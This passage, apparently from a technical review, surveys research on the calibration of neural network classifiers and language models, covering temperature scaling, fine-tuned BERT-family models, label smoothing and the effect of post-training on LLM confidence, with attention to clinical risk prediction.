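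These two trends can occur together because NLL heavily penalizes confident errors. Suppose that a network classifies 71 of 100 images correctly. It gives the true class a probability of 75% when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, so its average NLL is 0.87. After more training, it classifies 73 images correctly, with probabilities of 95% and 1%. Its average NLL rises to 1.28 because each error now adds twice as much to the total.

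Guo and colleagues concluded that the training that made the network more accurate had also made its probabilities less reliable. They attributed this to the growth of the logits described in the previous section.

Berta and colleagues later measured the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, separately in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The two errors reached their lowest points at different epochs, and the total validation loss was lowest at an epoch where neither error was at its minimum.

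### Temperature scaling

If training has made the logits too large, dividing them all by a suitable number should help. Guo and colleagues called this method temperature scaling. It has four steps:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out cases with known outcomes and record the logits.
3. Find the number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest NLL on these cases when it divides every logit.
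4. Divide the logits of all new cases by T before converting them to probabilities.

With two classes, the corrected probability is the sigmoid of z/T. With more classes, the network has one logit per class, and the same T divides all of them. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it.

The model from the previous section with logits of size 4 and 90% test accuracy makes a simple example:

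| T | Size of logits | Confidence | Held-out NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 4 | 98% | 0.418 |
| 1.5 | 2.67 | 94% | 0.334 |
| 1.82 | 2.20 | 90% | 0.325 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 79% | 0.367 |

The best temperature is 4 / ln 9 (about 1.82), which makes the model's confidence equal its accuracy. Changing the temperature does not change any of the model's answers, so 10% of them are still wrong.

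The results on real networks were striking for a method with one parameter:

| Data | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Birds, 200 species | ResNet, 50 layers, fine-tuned | 22.54% | 9.19% | 1.85% |
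| Cars, 196 classes | ResNet, 50 layers, fine-tuned | 14.28% | 4.3% | 2.35% |
| News, 20 topics | Averaging network | 20.06% | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters, 8 topics | Averaging network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |
| Film reviews, 2 classes | Tree-structured network | 11.81% | 6.63% | 1.84% |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | Tree-structured network | 49.5% | 6.71% | 2.56% |

The correction removed less of the calibration error on text than on images. It roughly halved the ECE on the 20-topic news dataset, and the Reuters model was already well calibrated without it.

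More flexible methods often did worse than temperature scaling. Matrix scaling, which lets every corrected logit depend on all the original ones, has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. Fitted on 5,000 images, it raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.49%. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin. It worked slightly better than temperature scaling on the 20 news topics, but raised the error rate on the bird photographs from 23% to 55% because it changed many predicted classes.

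*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, has since qualified this ranking. It covered nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, and ranked correction methods by how much they improved the Brier score. For problems with several classes, the best methods were carefully regularized forms of matrix scaling and of vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Plain matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling. For classical models on two-class tabular data, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected predictions. The benchmark does not include language models.

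### What theory adds, and the problem of rare outcomes

The idea behind temperature scaling is older than Guo and colleagues realized. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox published in 1958. Cox multiplied the logits of a two-class model by a number fitted to the outcomes, and took a value below 1 as a sign that the probabilities varied too much. That number is 1/T, and it is closely related to the calibration slope in medical statistics, except that the regression used to fit it has no intercept.

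Mattei and Loureiro also proved that a higher temperature always makes each prediction more uncertain, and that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes which class has the highest probability. They further proved that if the held-out cases include at least one misclassification, exactly one temperature gives the lowest loss, so any standard optimizer can find it.

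If the model classifies every held-out case correctly, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, which pushes every prediction toward complete certainty. This could easily happen with a rare outcome. At a death rate of 0.88%, a random sample of 200 discharged patients has a 17% chance of including no deaths. If every predicted risk in such a sample is below 50%, the model has classified every case correctly at the usual threshold, and the fitted correction would give every future patient a risk of essentially zero. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding slight regularization, and a larger sample also helps.

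The number of patients needed to estimate the temperature T depends on the event rate. *The Verification Tax* (2026) derives that each case provides roughly ε × ln²(1/ε) of information about T, where ε is the error rate. For rare outcomes, this value falls as errors become rarer, from 0.21 at a rate of 1% to 0.05 at 0.1%, which makes T harder to estimate, although the paper concludes the opposite. With 1,000 patients, the standard error of T would be about 0.07 at the 1% rate and 0.15 at the 0.1% rate, and both are small enough to detect doubled logits. The paper also estimates that fitting a temperature is about 20 times as data-efficient as estimating ECE from bins.

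The lack of an intercept is a more serious limitation for hospital models. Temperature scaling moves every probability toward or away from 50%, but a model's predictions for a rare outcome may be too spread out around a much lower value. Suppose two groups of patients have true risks of 0.37% and 2.7% (logits of −5.6 and −3.6), and the model predicts 0.14% and 6.9% (logits of −6.6 and −2.6). Correcting the first group would require a temperature of 1.18 and the second 0.72, so no single temperature works for both.

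Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues simplified into temperature scaling, replaces the logit z with a × z + b. With a = 0.5 and b = −2.3, it corrects both groups exactly. The intercept b also lets it undo a constant shift from class weighting, which temperature scaling cannot do. Guo and colleagues had little reason to notice this difference, because methods with and without an intercept gave the same ECE of 1.84% on the two-class film reviews. In *CalArena*, Platt scaling on the logits was among the three best methods for two-class problems.

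Temperature scaling leaves yes-or-no decisions unchanged only at a threshold of 50%. AUROC stays the same, but a temperature of 1.82 raises a predicted risk of 1% to 7.4%. A hospital that flags patients at 7%, as NYUTron's developers did, would have to choose a new threshold after scaling.

### Newer image networks

Guo and colleagues suggested that calibration was getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found no such general trend. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The Vision Transformer, which applies BERT's basic architecture to images, was among the best.

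Larger models within a family still tended to have a slightly higher ECE on ordinary test images, but they were usually better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. The amount of pre-training data made almost no difference. For one ResNet-based model, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85% with either 1.3 million or 300 million pre-training images.

Minderer and colleagues also found that, in one group of models, more accurate models had a higher or a lower ECE depending on the number of bins. With more bins, each contains fewer cases, and the resulting noise inflates ECE more for less accurate models. They found similar relationships between model families with NLL and the Brier score, so their main conclusion does not depend on the number of bins.

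Guo and colleagues suspected that architecture was the main cause of the differences in calibration, but later results conflict with this. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was better calibrated than a Vision Transformer when both learned from labeled images. Versions of both architectures trained to match images with captions were overconfident, which points to the training data and objective as a cause.

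*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) reports that many newer networks, including Vision Transformers, tend to be underconfident rather than overconfident, and that several existing corrections make this worse. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, also found underconfidence in three newer networks on ImageNet. Their version of ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4%, mostly because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6%.

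For EVA, another of the underconfident networks, temperature scaling fitted on ordinary photographs increased the ECE by 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points on the two most severe levels of image corruption. This is probably because corruption lowers accuracy more than confidence, and temperature scaling had removed the initial underconfidence that partly offset this effect. Guo and colleagues assumed that held-out and future cases come from the same distribution, which a hospital cannot take for granted when its patients or documentation style change.

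Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned four kinds of network on medical images: breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans. Unlike on ImageNet, convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than transformers on all four datasets. Temperature scaling was one of the two most reliable corrections, but it helped much less on three of the datasets than it had on ImageNet. A hospital therefore cannot infer a medical model's calibration from how its architecture performs on everyday photographs, and it has even less basis for doing so if the model reads notes.

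### The evidence on fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues' 2017 experiments included no transformers or clinical notes. But Wang and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that fine-tuning often worsens overconfidence, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites it as evidence that modern networks, "including transformers", can become overconfident after training.

Only two of the 19 networks that Guo and colleagues measured, those for birds and cars, were fine-tuned from a pre-trained network. The study did not measure how fine-tuning changed their calibration. Like ClinicalBERT, the original ImageNet network had no outputs for the new task, so its calibration on that task could not be measured before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues also did not train the same networks on birds and cars from scratch for comparison. The ECE was 9.19% for the bird network and 4.3% for the car network,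 compared with 5.48% and 6.28% for the ImageNet networks, so one was higher than both and the other lower. Most of the models that Minderer and colleagues found to be well calibrated had also been pre-trained and fine-tuned, so this procedure does not inevitably cause poor calibration.

The training curve supports the claim better, because fine-tuning normally uses the same loss. But the NLL in that curve rose only after 250 passes through the data, while NYUTron's developers allowed at most ten. Fine-tuning could still cause the same problem, since a large pre-trained model may need far fewer passes to fit its training set, but the difference in training length means the problem has to be measured in fine-tuned models.

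Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama3-8B, a general language model, as they fine-tuned it on multiple-choice science questions. ECE was lowest early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. They saw the same pattern in a Vision Transformer and a 50-layer ResNet. These results are direct evidence that prolonged fine-tuning can worsen calibration, though they compare later stages of fine-tuning with an early stage, not with the original model.

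The choice of starting point can reverse the result. When Xie and colleagues compared the ResNet at epochs 40, 60 and 200, ECE was highest at epoch 40 and lowest at epoch 60, so calibration worsened between epochs 60 and 200 but improved between epochs 40 and 200. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) compared generative language models before and after fine-tuning, and found that calibration worsened in 112 of 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure and improved in the other 104.

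## Experiments on fine-tuned text classifiers

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuned text classifiers are well calibrated. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes BERT and its successor RoBERTa as well calibrated after fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning often worsens overconfidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says that models of this family tend to be moderately well calibrated but can become overconfident. Experiments support each view. Nearly all of them use general English text rather than hospital notes, but they fine-tune the same kind of network as ClinicalBERT with the same loss.

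### Low calibration error with large training sets

The survey relies on *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020), which covers three tasks. In SNLI, the model predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In Quora Question Pairs, it predicts whether two questions mean the same thing, and in SWAG it picks the most plausible of four continuations of a sentence. Each task has a second dataset for testing the model on unfamiliar material. SNLI is paired with MNLI, which covers more genres of writing; Quora Question Pairs with sentence pairs from Twitter; and SWAG with HellaSWAG, a version designed to be harder for language models.

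Desai and Durrett fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but more pre-training. They also trained two much smaller networks, DA and ESIM, which start from ready-made word vectors but have no other pre-training. The table gives the ECE of each model in percent, averaged over five runs for the fine-tuned models:

| Test data | DA | ESIM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
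| SNLI (familiar) | 1.02 | 1.33 | 2.54 | 1.93 |
| Quora (familiar) | 3.37 | 3.65 | 2.71 | 2.33 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 5.98 | 7.01 | 2.49 | 1.76 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 8.79 | 12.78 | 7.03 | 3.62 |
| Twitter (shifted) | 9.79 | 8.38 | 8.51 | 9.55 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 40.37 | 19.57 | 12.62 | 11.93 |

On familiar data, both fine-tuned models had an ECE below 3%. The small networks had a slightly lower ECE on SNLI and a clearly higher one on SWAG. On shifted data, RoBERTa's ECE was between 3.6% and 11.9%, well below that of both small networks on two of the three datasets. These results are the strongest evidence against a blanket claim that fine-tuned language models are badly calibrated.

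This comparison is weaker evidence that pre-training improves calibration, because the networks also differ in design and size. BERT has 110 million parameters, ESIM 4 million and DA fewer than 400,000. The fine-tuned models were also mostly overconfident. When Desai and Durrett fitted temperatures to correct them, five of the six values for familiar data were above 1, with a maximum of 1.39. For the unfamiliar Twitter and HellaSWAG data, the best temperatures were between 2.8 and 3.6, so the logits were about three times too large. *UAT-LITE* (2026) reports that a much smaller change to the text, randomly swapping 5% of the characters in 500 examples, substantially worsened a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy and calibration.

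### Higher calibration error with small training sets

Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, reported that BERT was severely miscalibrated after they fine-tuned it to sort newsgroup posts, scientific articles and Yahoo Answers questions by topic. Its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 6.7% to 11.6%. On 15 newsgroup topics, BERT was more accurate than a small convolutional network (87.4% against 83.9%) but less well calibrated (ECE of 9.5% against 4.0%). It was also confident about posts from five other topics, for which every available label was wrong.

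Kong and colleagues blamed overparametrization. A network built to absorb enormous amounts of unlabeled text can easily overfit a few thousand labeled examples. But they did not vary the number of parameters to test this, and Desai and Durrett had obtained good calibration from a BERT of the same size. The two studies differ in several other ways:

| | Desai and Durrett | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
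| Training texts or pairs | 73,547 to 549,368 | 7,010 to 22,552 |
| BERT parameters per training example | 200 to 1,500 | 4,900 to 15,700 |
| Passes through the training data | up to 3 | up to 5 or 10 |
| Possible answers | 2 to 4 | 8 to 134 |
| BERT's accuracy | 79% to 90% | 72% to 87% |
| BERT's ECE | 2.5% to 2.7% | 6.7% to 11.6% |

Overparametrization is a better explanation if it means parameters per training example. Repeating the training examples probably matters too. With all 20 newsgroup topics, BERT received at most about 2,800 weight updates, compared with up to 103,000 on SNLI. But it was trained on each post up to ten times, which gave it more opportunity to memorize the labels.

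These two factors do not fully explain the calibration error. The model that sorted questions into ten Yahoo topics was trained on 20,000 questions for at most five passes, at a lower learning rate than the others, and had an ECE of 10.5%. The model for 134 scientific fields had only slightly more data and up to ten passes, yet its ECE was 6.7%. The Yahoo model was less accurate (72% against 79%), and if two models are equally confident, the less accurate one is more overconfident.

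More recent results also link small datasets to poor calibration, though not consistently. *HypeLoRA* (Trojan and Gebala, 2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on several standard language tasks. The model's ECE was between 10% and 14% on the three tasks with 2,500 to 8,500 training examples, 3.5% on one with 67,000 and 7.2% on one with 105,000. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) varied the amount of data within a single task and found that ECE did not fall steadily as the data grew. ECE was highest with 10% of the data (9.6%) and lowest with 20% (4.1%), but the differences between sizes were about as large as those between repeated runs. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 5% of the data and by 6.6 points with all of it. A much simpler classifier based on short sequences of words had a higher ECE at the same two sizes, 12.3% and 15.9%.

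Fine-tuned models can be overconfident even when the training set is large. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Bio-ClinicalBERT, which was pre-trained on clinical notes, and three related models on 183,758 Reddit posts, sorted into four categories by the forum they came from. They trained each model three times, stopping when the loss on held-out posts no longer improved. All twelve resulting models were still overconfident, with fitted temperatures of 1.47 to 1.52 for Bio-ClinicalBERT and 1.32 to 1.45 for the others. Temperature scaling brought every ECE below 1.1%.

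However, Boulila and colleagues also used class weights and added altered copies of posts from the smaller categories. Posts about schizophrenia made up 13% of the training set but only 0.3% of the test set. The fitted temperatures therefore reflect this rebalancing as well as fine-tuning.

### How confidence changes during training

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) followed RoBERTa and T5 (which produces its answers as text) through training. This approach can show when overconfidence develops, which a comparison of finished models cannot. They varied six factors: dataset difficulty, the number of training examples, training steps and trainable parameters, model size, and whether the model was pre-trained.

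The training curves have two phases. At first, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up when confidence rises faster and down when accuracy does. Later, accuracy levels off while confidence keeps rising, and ECE rises with it. Confidence in wrong answers increases throughout both phases.

Chen and colleagues tested Kong and colleagues' explanation more directly. They kept the pre-trained network fixed and trained only adapters, small modules inserted between its layers. As they widened the adapters from 1 unit to 1,024, accuracy barely changed, but confidence and ECE rose. When they instead trained only 1 to 50 extra input vectors, accuracy and confidence rose together as they added vectors, and ECE fell. Extra trainable parameters thus harmed calibration only once the model could already do the task well. Larger versions of T5 followed the same pattern. ECE fell with size on film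 reviews and MNLI, where accuracy was still improving, and rose on Yahoo questions, where accuracy was not improving.

After fine-tuning on MNLI, RoBERTa was right 85.9% of the time with an average confidence of 96.2%. It trained on about 373,000 examples, so a lack of data probably didn't cause this ten-point gap. Long training is a more plausible cause. In their experiment on training steps, Chen and colleagues trained on MNLI for 225,000 steps, more than four times the maximum for Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa on SNLI. But MNLI is also more varied than SNLI, and the two groups used different fine-tuning methods.

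*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) examines training examples on which people disagree, including SNLI pairs with labels from 100 annotators each. If 60 annotators choose one answer and 40 another, a well-calibrated model should give the first answer a probability of about 60%, but standard fine-tuning uses only the majority label. Over five passes, RoBERTa's loss fell even on the most contested pairs, so the model was learning to be more certain than the annotators as a group, and its average confidence reached 96%. Hospital data pose a similar problem because they record what happened to each patient, not how likely it was.

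Chen and colleagues treat high confidence in wrong answers as a calibration error in its own right. Their RoBERTa model's average confidence on MNLI was 97.6% when it was right and 87.4% when it was wrong. The second figure does not prove that the model is miscalibrated. A model that gives every answer 86% confidence and is right 86% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it has 86% confidence in its wrong answers.

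Reducing confidence in wrong answers can make calibration worse. Chen and colleagues trained a second model to judge whether T5's answers were correct, and used its output as the new confidence. On Amazon food reviews, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 82% to 3%, but ECE rose from 4.9% to 20.7%. Half of the answers in the second model's training data were wrong, because the researchers had balanced it, but T5 got only 9% of the test reviews wrong. By the odds formula for class weighting, this balancing turns a 91% chance of being right into 50% confidence.

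### The forgetting hypothesis

Overfitting explains a fine-tuned model's excess confidence on familiar text more easily than its high confidence on text unrelated to its task. To explain the latter, He, Chen and Zhu (2023), in *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, suggested that the model forgets part of what it learned in pre-training.

They first tested RoBERTa before fine-tuning, on its pre-training task of filling in masked words. With 15% of the words masked, its ECE was between 2.7% and 7.5% across seven collections of text. With half masked, it was between 4.3% and 10.1%, a modest increase considering how much of the text was missing.

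He and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on Quora Question Pairs and measured its confidence on passages from Wikipedia, which are not question pairs. Throughout training, it was more confident about these passages than about real question pairs. After three passes through the training data, its average confidence on the Wikipedia passages was close to 100%. Chen and colleagues found similarly high confidence in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its average confidence was 95% on passages from novels and 96% on strings of random words.

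Tests on irrelevant text show that confidence does not reliably indicate whether an input is irrelevant. They do not measure calibration on the task itself, because irrelevant inputs have no correct answer and ECE is undefined for them.

The proposed mechanism involves the network's representation of a text, which is a list of numbers. After pre-training, different kinds of text have clearly different representations, but fine-tuning trains the network only to separate the answers to one task. He et al. plotted the representations and found that those of Quora questions, Twitter sentences and Wikipedia passages were much harder to tell apart after fine-tuning. The classifier then treats a Wikipedia passage like an easy case from its training data.

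If forgetting causes the overconfidence, preserving the pre-trained network should reduce it. He and colleagues tried several ways to do this:

- **Adapters** leave the original weights unchanged and train only the small inserted modules.
- **LoRA** also freezes the original weights, and adds to some of the weight matrices the product of two thin trainable ones. For a matrix of 768 by 768 and a thickness of 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.
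- **Pre-trained weight decay** trains all the weights but penalizes their squared distance from the pre-trained values.
- **Mixout** resets a random selection of weights to their pre-trained values at each training step.
- **Joint training** continues the masked-word task alongside the new one, using either text from the new task or text from Wikipedia.

The table shows the resulting ECE in percent, averaged over five runs. The first three datasets are familiar and the last three shifted.

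| Method | SNLI | Quora | SWAG | MNLI | Twitter | HellaSWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21 | 2.44 | 1.38 | 4.06 | 10.09 | 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32 | 1.37 | 3.25 | 1.98 | 9.84 | 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28 | 1.05 | 5.12 | 1.70 | 8.55 | 4.38 |
| Pre-trained weight decay | 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 0.87 | 8.01 | 8.21 |
| Mixout | 1.70 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 1.14 | 5.75 | 7.52 |
| Joint, task text | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.26 | 6.49 | 7.64 |
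| Joint, Wikipedia | 1.09 | 0.91 | 1.94 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 5.23 |

Every method lowered ECE on SNLI and Quora, and nearly every one lowered it on the shifted data. But on SWAG, LoRA raised ECE from 1.38% to 5.12%, and adapters raised it to 3.25%. LoRA also reduced accuracy on all three familiar datasets, by 2.0 to 4.0 percentage points. The SWAG model may have learned too little in three passes and therefore be underconfident, but ECE does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

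The improvements are consistent with the forgetting hypothesis but do not establish it. All of these methods also make it harder for the network to memorize its training labels, which would improve calibration even if forgetting played no role. Joint training on task text kept the representations of Wikipedia passages easy to distinguish, but the model remained too confident about them, so keeping the pre-trained features was not enough to prevent overconfidence. Joint training on Wikipedia did reduce this confidence, but it also exposed the model to more varied text, which could explain the reduction. He and colleagues also chose the settings for joint training using labeled validation data from the shifted datasets, which a hospital would not have for future changes in its notes.

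Later comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning also had mixed results. Trojan and Gebala found a clear benefit on a task that involved judging whether a passage answers a question, where LoRA halved ECE from 7.2% to 3.6%. On two other tasks, LoRA had the higher ECE (4.6% against 3.5%, and 12.4% against 10.4%), but these differences were smaller than the variation between runs of full fine-tuning. In Steele's experiment, average confidence was 76% with LoRA and 96% with full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. That rate was a tenth of the one He and colleagues chose for LoRA on the same task, so LoRA's effect on confidence probably depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

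### Label smoothing

Changing the training labels can also limit confidence. Label smoothing lowers the target for the recorded answer from 100% to a value such as 90% and divides the rest among the other answers. The loss then reaches its minimum at a finite logit, even for a case the model has memorized.

The effect of label smoothing depends on how overconfident the model already is. Desai and Durrett's models were well calibrated on data similar to their training data, and smoothing made their calibration worse there, raising RoBERTa's ECE on SWAG from 1.8% to 8.8%. On HellaSWAG, where the same model was overconfident, smoothing lowered ECE from 11.9% to 2.1%. Kong and colleagues started with poorly calibrated models, and smoothing helped on all six of their datasets. On the dataset with 20 newsgroup topics, for example, ECE fell from 11.6% to 6.2%.

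Smoothing lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers. In the RoBERTa model that Chen and colleagues trained on MNLI, it cut average confidence in right answers from 98% to 88% and in wrong answers from 87% to 79%. This improved calibration, but the confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than before. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2023) found that loss functions that penalize confidence improve calibration but reduce accuracy somewhat.

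These experiments did not involve predicting a rare event, for which standard label smoothing would be a poor choice. With two possible outcomes and a target of 90%, the expected loss for patients with a true risk q is lowest at a predicted risk of

p = 0.9 × q + 0.1 × (1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

A true risk of 0.1% becomes 10.1%, 1% becomes 10.8% and 20% becomes 26%. If the model reached this minimum, no patient would have a predicted risk below 10%, and NYUTron's 7% threshold would flag everyone. There would be few false reassurances only because no patient would be classified as low risk. A hospital could reverse the formula to recover q, but it would then rely on small differences between predictions just above 10%.

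### What to compare a fine-tuned classifier with

A claim that fine-tuning worsens calibration must state its baseline, and an untrained classifier is not a suitable one. An untrained classifier with two outputs usually gives probabilities near 50%. If the two answers are equally common, it is right about half the time, so its ECE is close to zero and almost any fine-tuned model will look worse. But when the outcome is death within a week, at a rate of 0.88%, its predicted risks are about 49 percentage points too high and almost any fine-tuned model will look much better. Neither comparison measures what the language model had learned before fine-tuning.

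The masked-word task provides a meaningful score before fine-tuning, but for a different task. Here are RoBERTa's ECE values from He and colleagues, in percent, on the same six datasets:

| Text | Masked words, before fine-tuning | Classification, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 2.99 | 2.21 |
| Quora (familiar) | 4.23 | 2.44 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 5.67 | 1.38 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 2.68 | 4.06 |
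| Twitter (shifted) | 7.52 | 10.09 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 3.18 | 8.80 |

After fine-tuning, ECE was lower on all the familiar datasets and higher on all the shifted ones. These differences cannot measure the effect of fine-tuning, because the original model chose one word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, while the fine-tuned model chose between a few answers. The contrast between familiar and shifted text is more informative, because the original model's calibration was not comparably worse on the shifted datasets as a group.

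Chen and colleagues avoided the change of task by turning classification into a masked-word problem. For a film review, they added "It was" and a masked word, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "good" and "bad". The model can do this without labeled examples, so its confidence before fine-tuning is meaningful. As they increased the number of training examples from zero, T5's confidence dropped at first, while RoBERTa's rose from the start. ECE moved up and down in this early phase, so fine-tuning did not always harm calibration at first.

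They also trained the same architectures from random weights, which isolated the effect of pre-training better than Desai and Durrett's experiments did. Pre-training lowered ECE on film reviews and news topics but made little difference on MNLI and Yahoo questions. These results are relevant to the separate question of whether a developer should start from a pre-trained model, and they don't support the idea that doing so generally makes ECE worse.

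Results on shifted test data also need a stated comparison, because calibration does not always worsen on unfamiliar text. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs written by people to defeat such models, its accuracy was 30% and its confidence was 91%. But when they fine-tuned it on a difficult set of sentiment examples and tested it on easier product reviews, ECE fell from 17.1% to 12.5% on one set of reviews and 9.3% on another, because accuracy rose while confidence stayed the same.

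For a clinical model with a newly attached classifier, the most practical comparison is still an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. Measuring calibration slope, calibration intercept and discrimination at each checkpoint on the same held-out notes would show whether further fine-tuning made the predicted risks more extreme and whether it also improved discrimination.

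## Experiments on generative models, general and medical

A generative model writes its answer as text, so researchers can directly compare its calibration before and after further training, which they cannot do with ClinicalBERT. The results depend on what the training rewards and how researchers measure confidence.

### Token probability and stated confidence

At each step, a generative model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the point where the answer belongs. The probability of the chosen letter is the closest equivalent to a classifier's output, but chatbot users normally don't see it.

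To measure stated confidence, researchers ask the model how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100, and it writes a number such as 90. The model generates this number like any other text, so it may not match the token probability of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and poorly calibrated on the other.

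In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) recorded token probabilities and stated confidence for nine chat models on 2,522 questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Typical stated confidence was 90 or higher for every model. For GPT-3.5 it was 100, although the model answered only about 60% of the questions correctly.

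They also found that token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.87 compared with 0.51 to 0.70. When GPT-4o's token probability rounded to 100%, 98% of its answers were right, compared with 66% of the rest.

Token probabilities were still too high in most models. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.35 for Gemma 2-9b. Gemma's probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but taken at face value they did worse than a constant confidence of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

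### Calibration before and after post-training

A base model has had only pre-training. Developers turn it into a chat assistant through post-training, which usually starts with example conversations (instruction tuning). Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

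Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested the post-trained versions twice, once with the plain prompt they had used for the base models and once with the chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities in percent:

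| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Post-training raised ECE in all six models, and most of the increase appeared even without the chat template. With the plain prompt, average accuracy rose from 68% to 72%, but the models became much worse at indicating when they were wrong. With the chat template, the smallest Gemma model was right 58% of the time. At that accuracy, 100% confidence in every answer would give an ECE of 42%, so almost no uncertainty remained in its probabilities.

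In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in four model families. Across the MMLU subjects, the post-trained Gemma 3 12B had an average ECE of 23.7%. Fitting a temperature for each subject lowered it to 9.8%, so overly large logits caused much of the error.

The training targets offer a plausible explanation. Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy over an enormous amount of text, which leaves less room for memorizing individual examples than fine-tuning on a few thousand labels does. Reinforcement learning maximizes a reward instead. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. A model that chooses A with probability p earns on average

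0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest when p is 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at 0.7. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the effect. Human preferences can make the overconfidence worse, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which reward models gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were correct.

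Developers apply several post-training steps between published versions of a model, so comparing those versions cannot show which step harmed calibration. There is also little public information about the most capable commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that none included calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them, and they showed that post-training had harmed calibration.

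### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a post-trained model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed each of a question's four answer options in the conversation, either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct.

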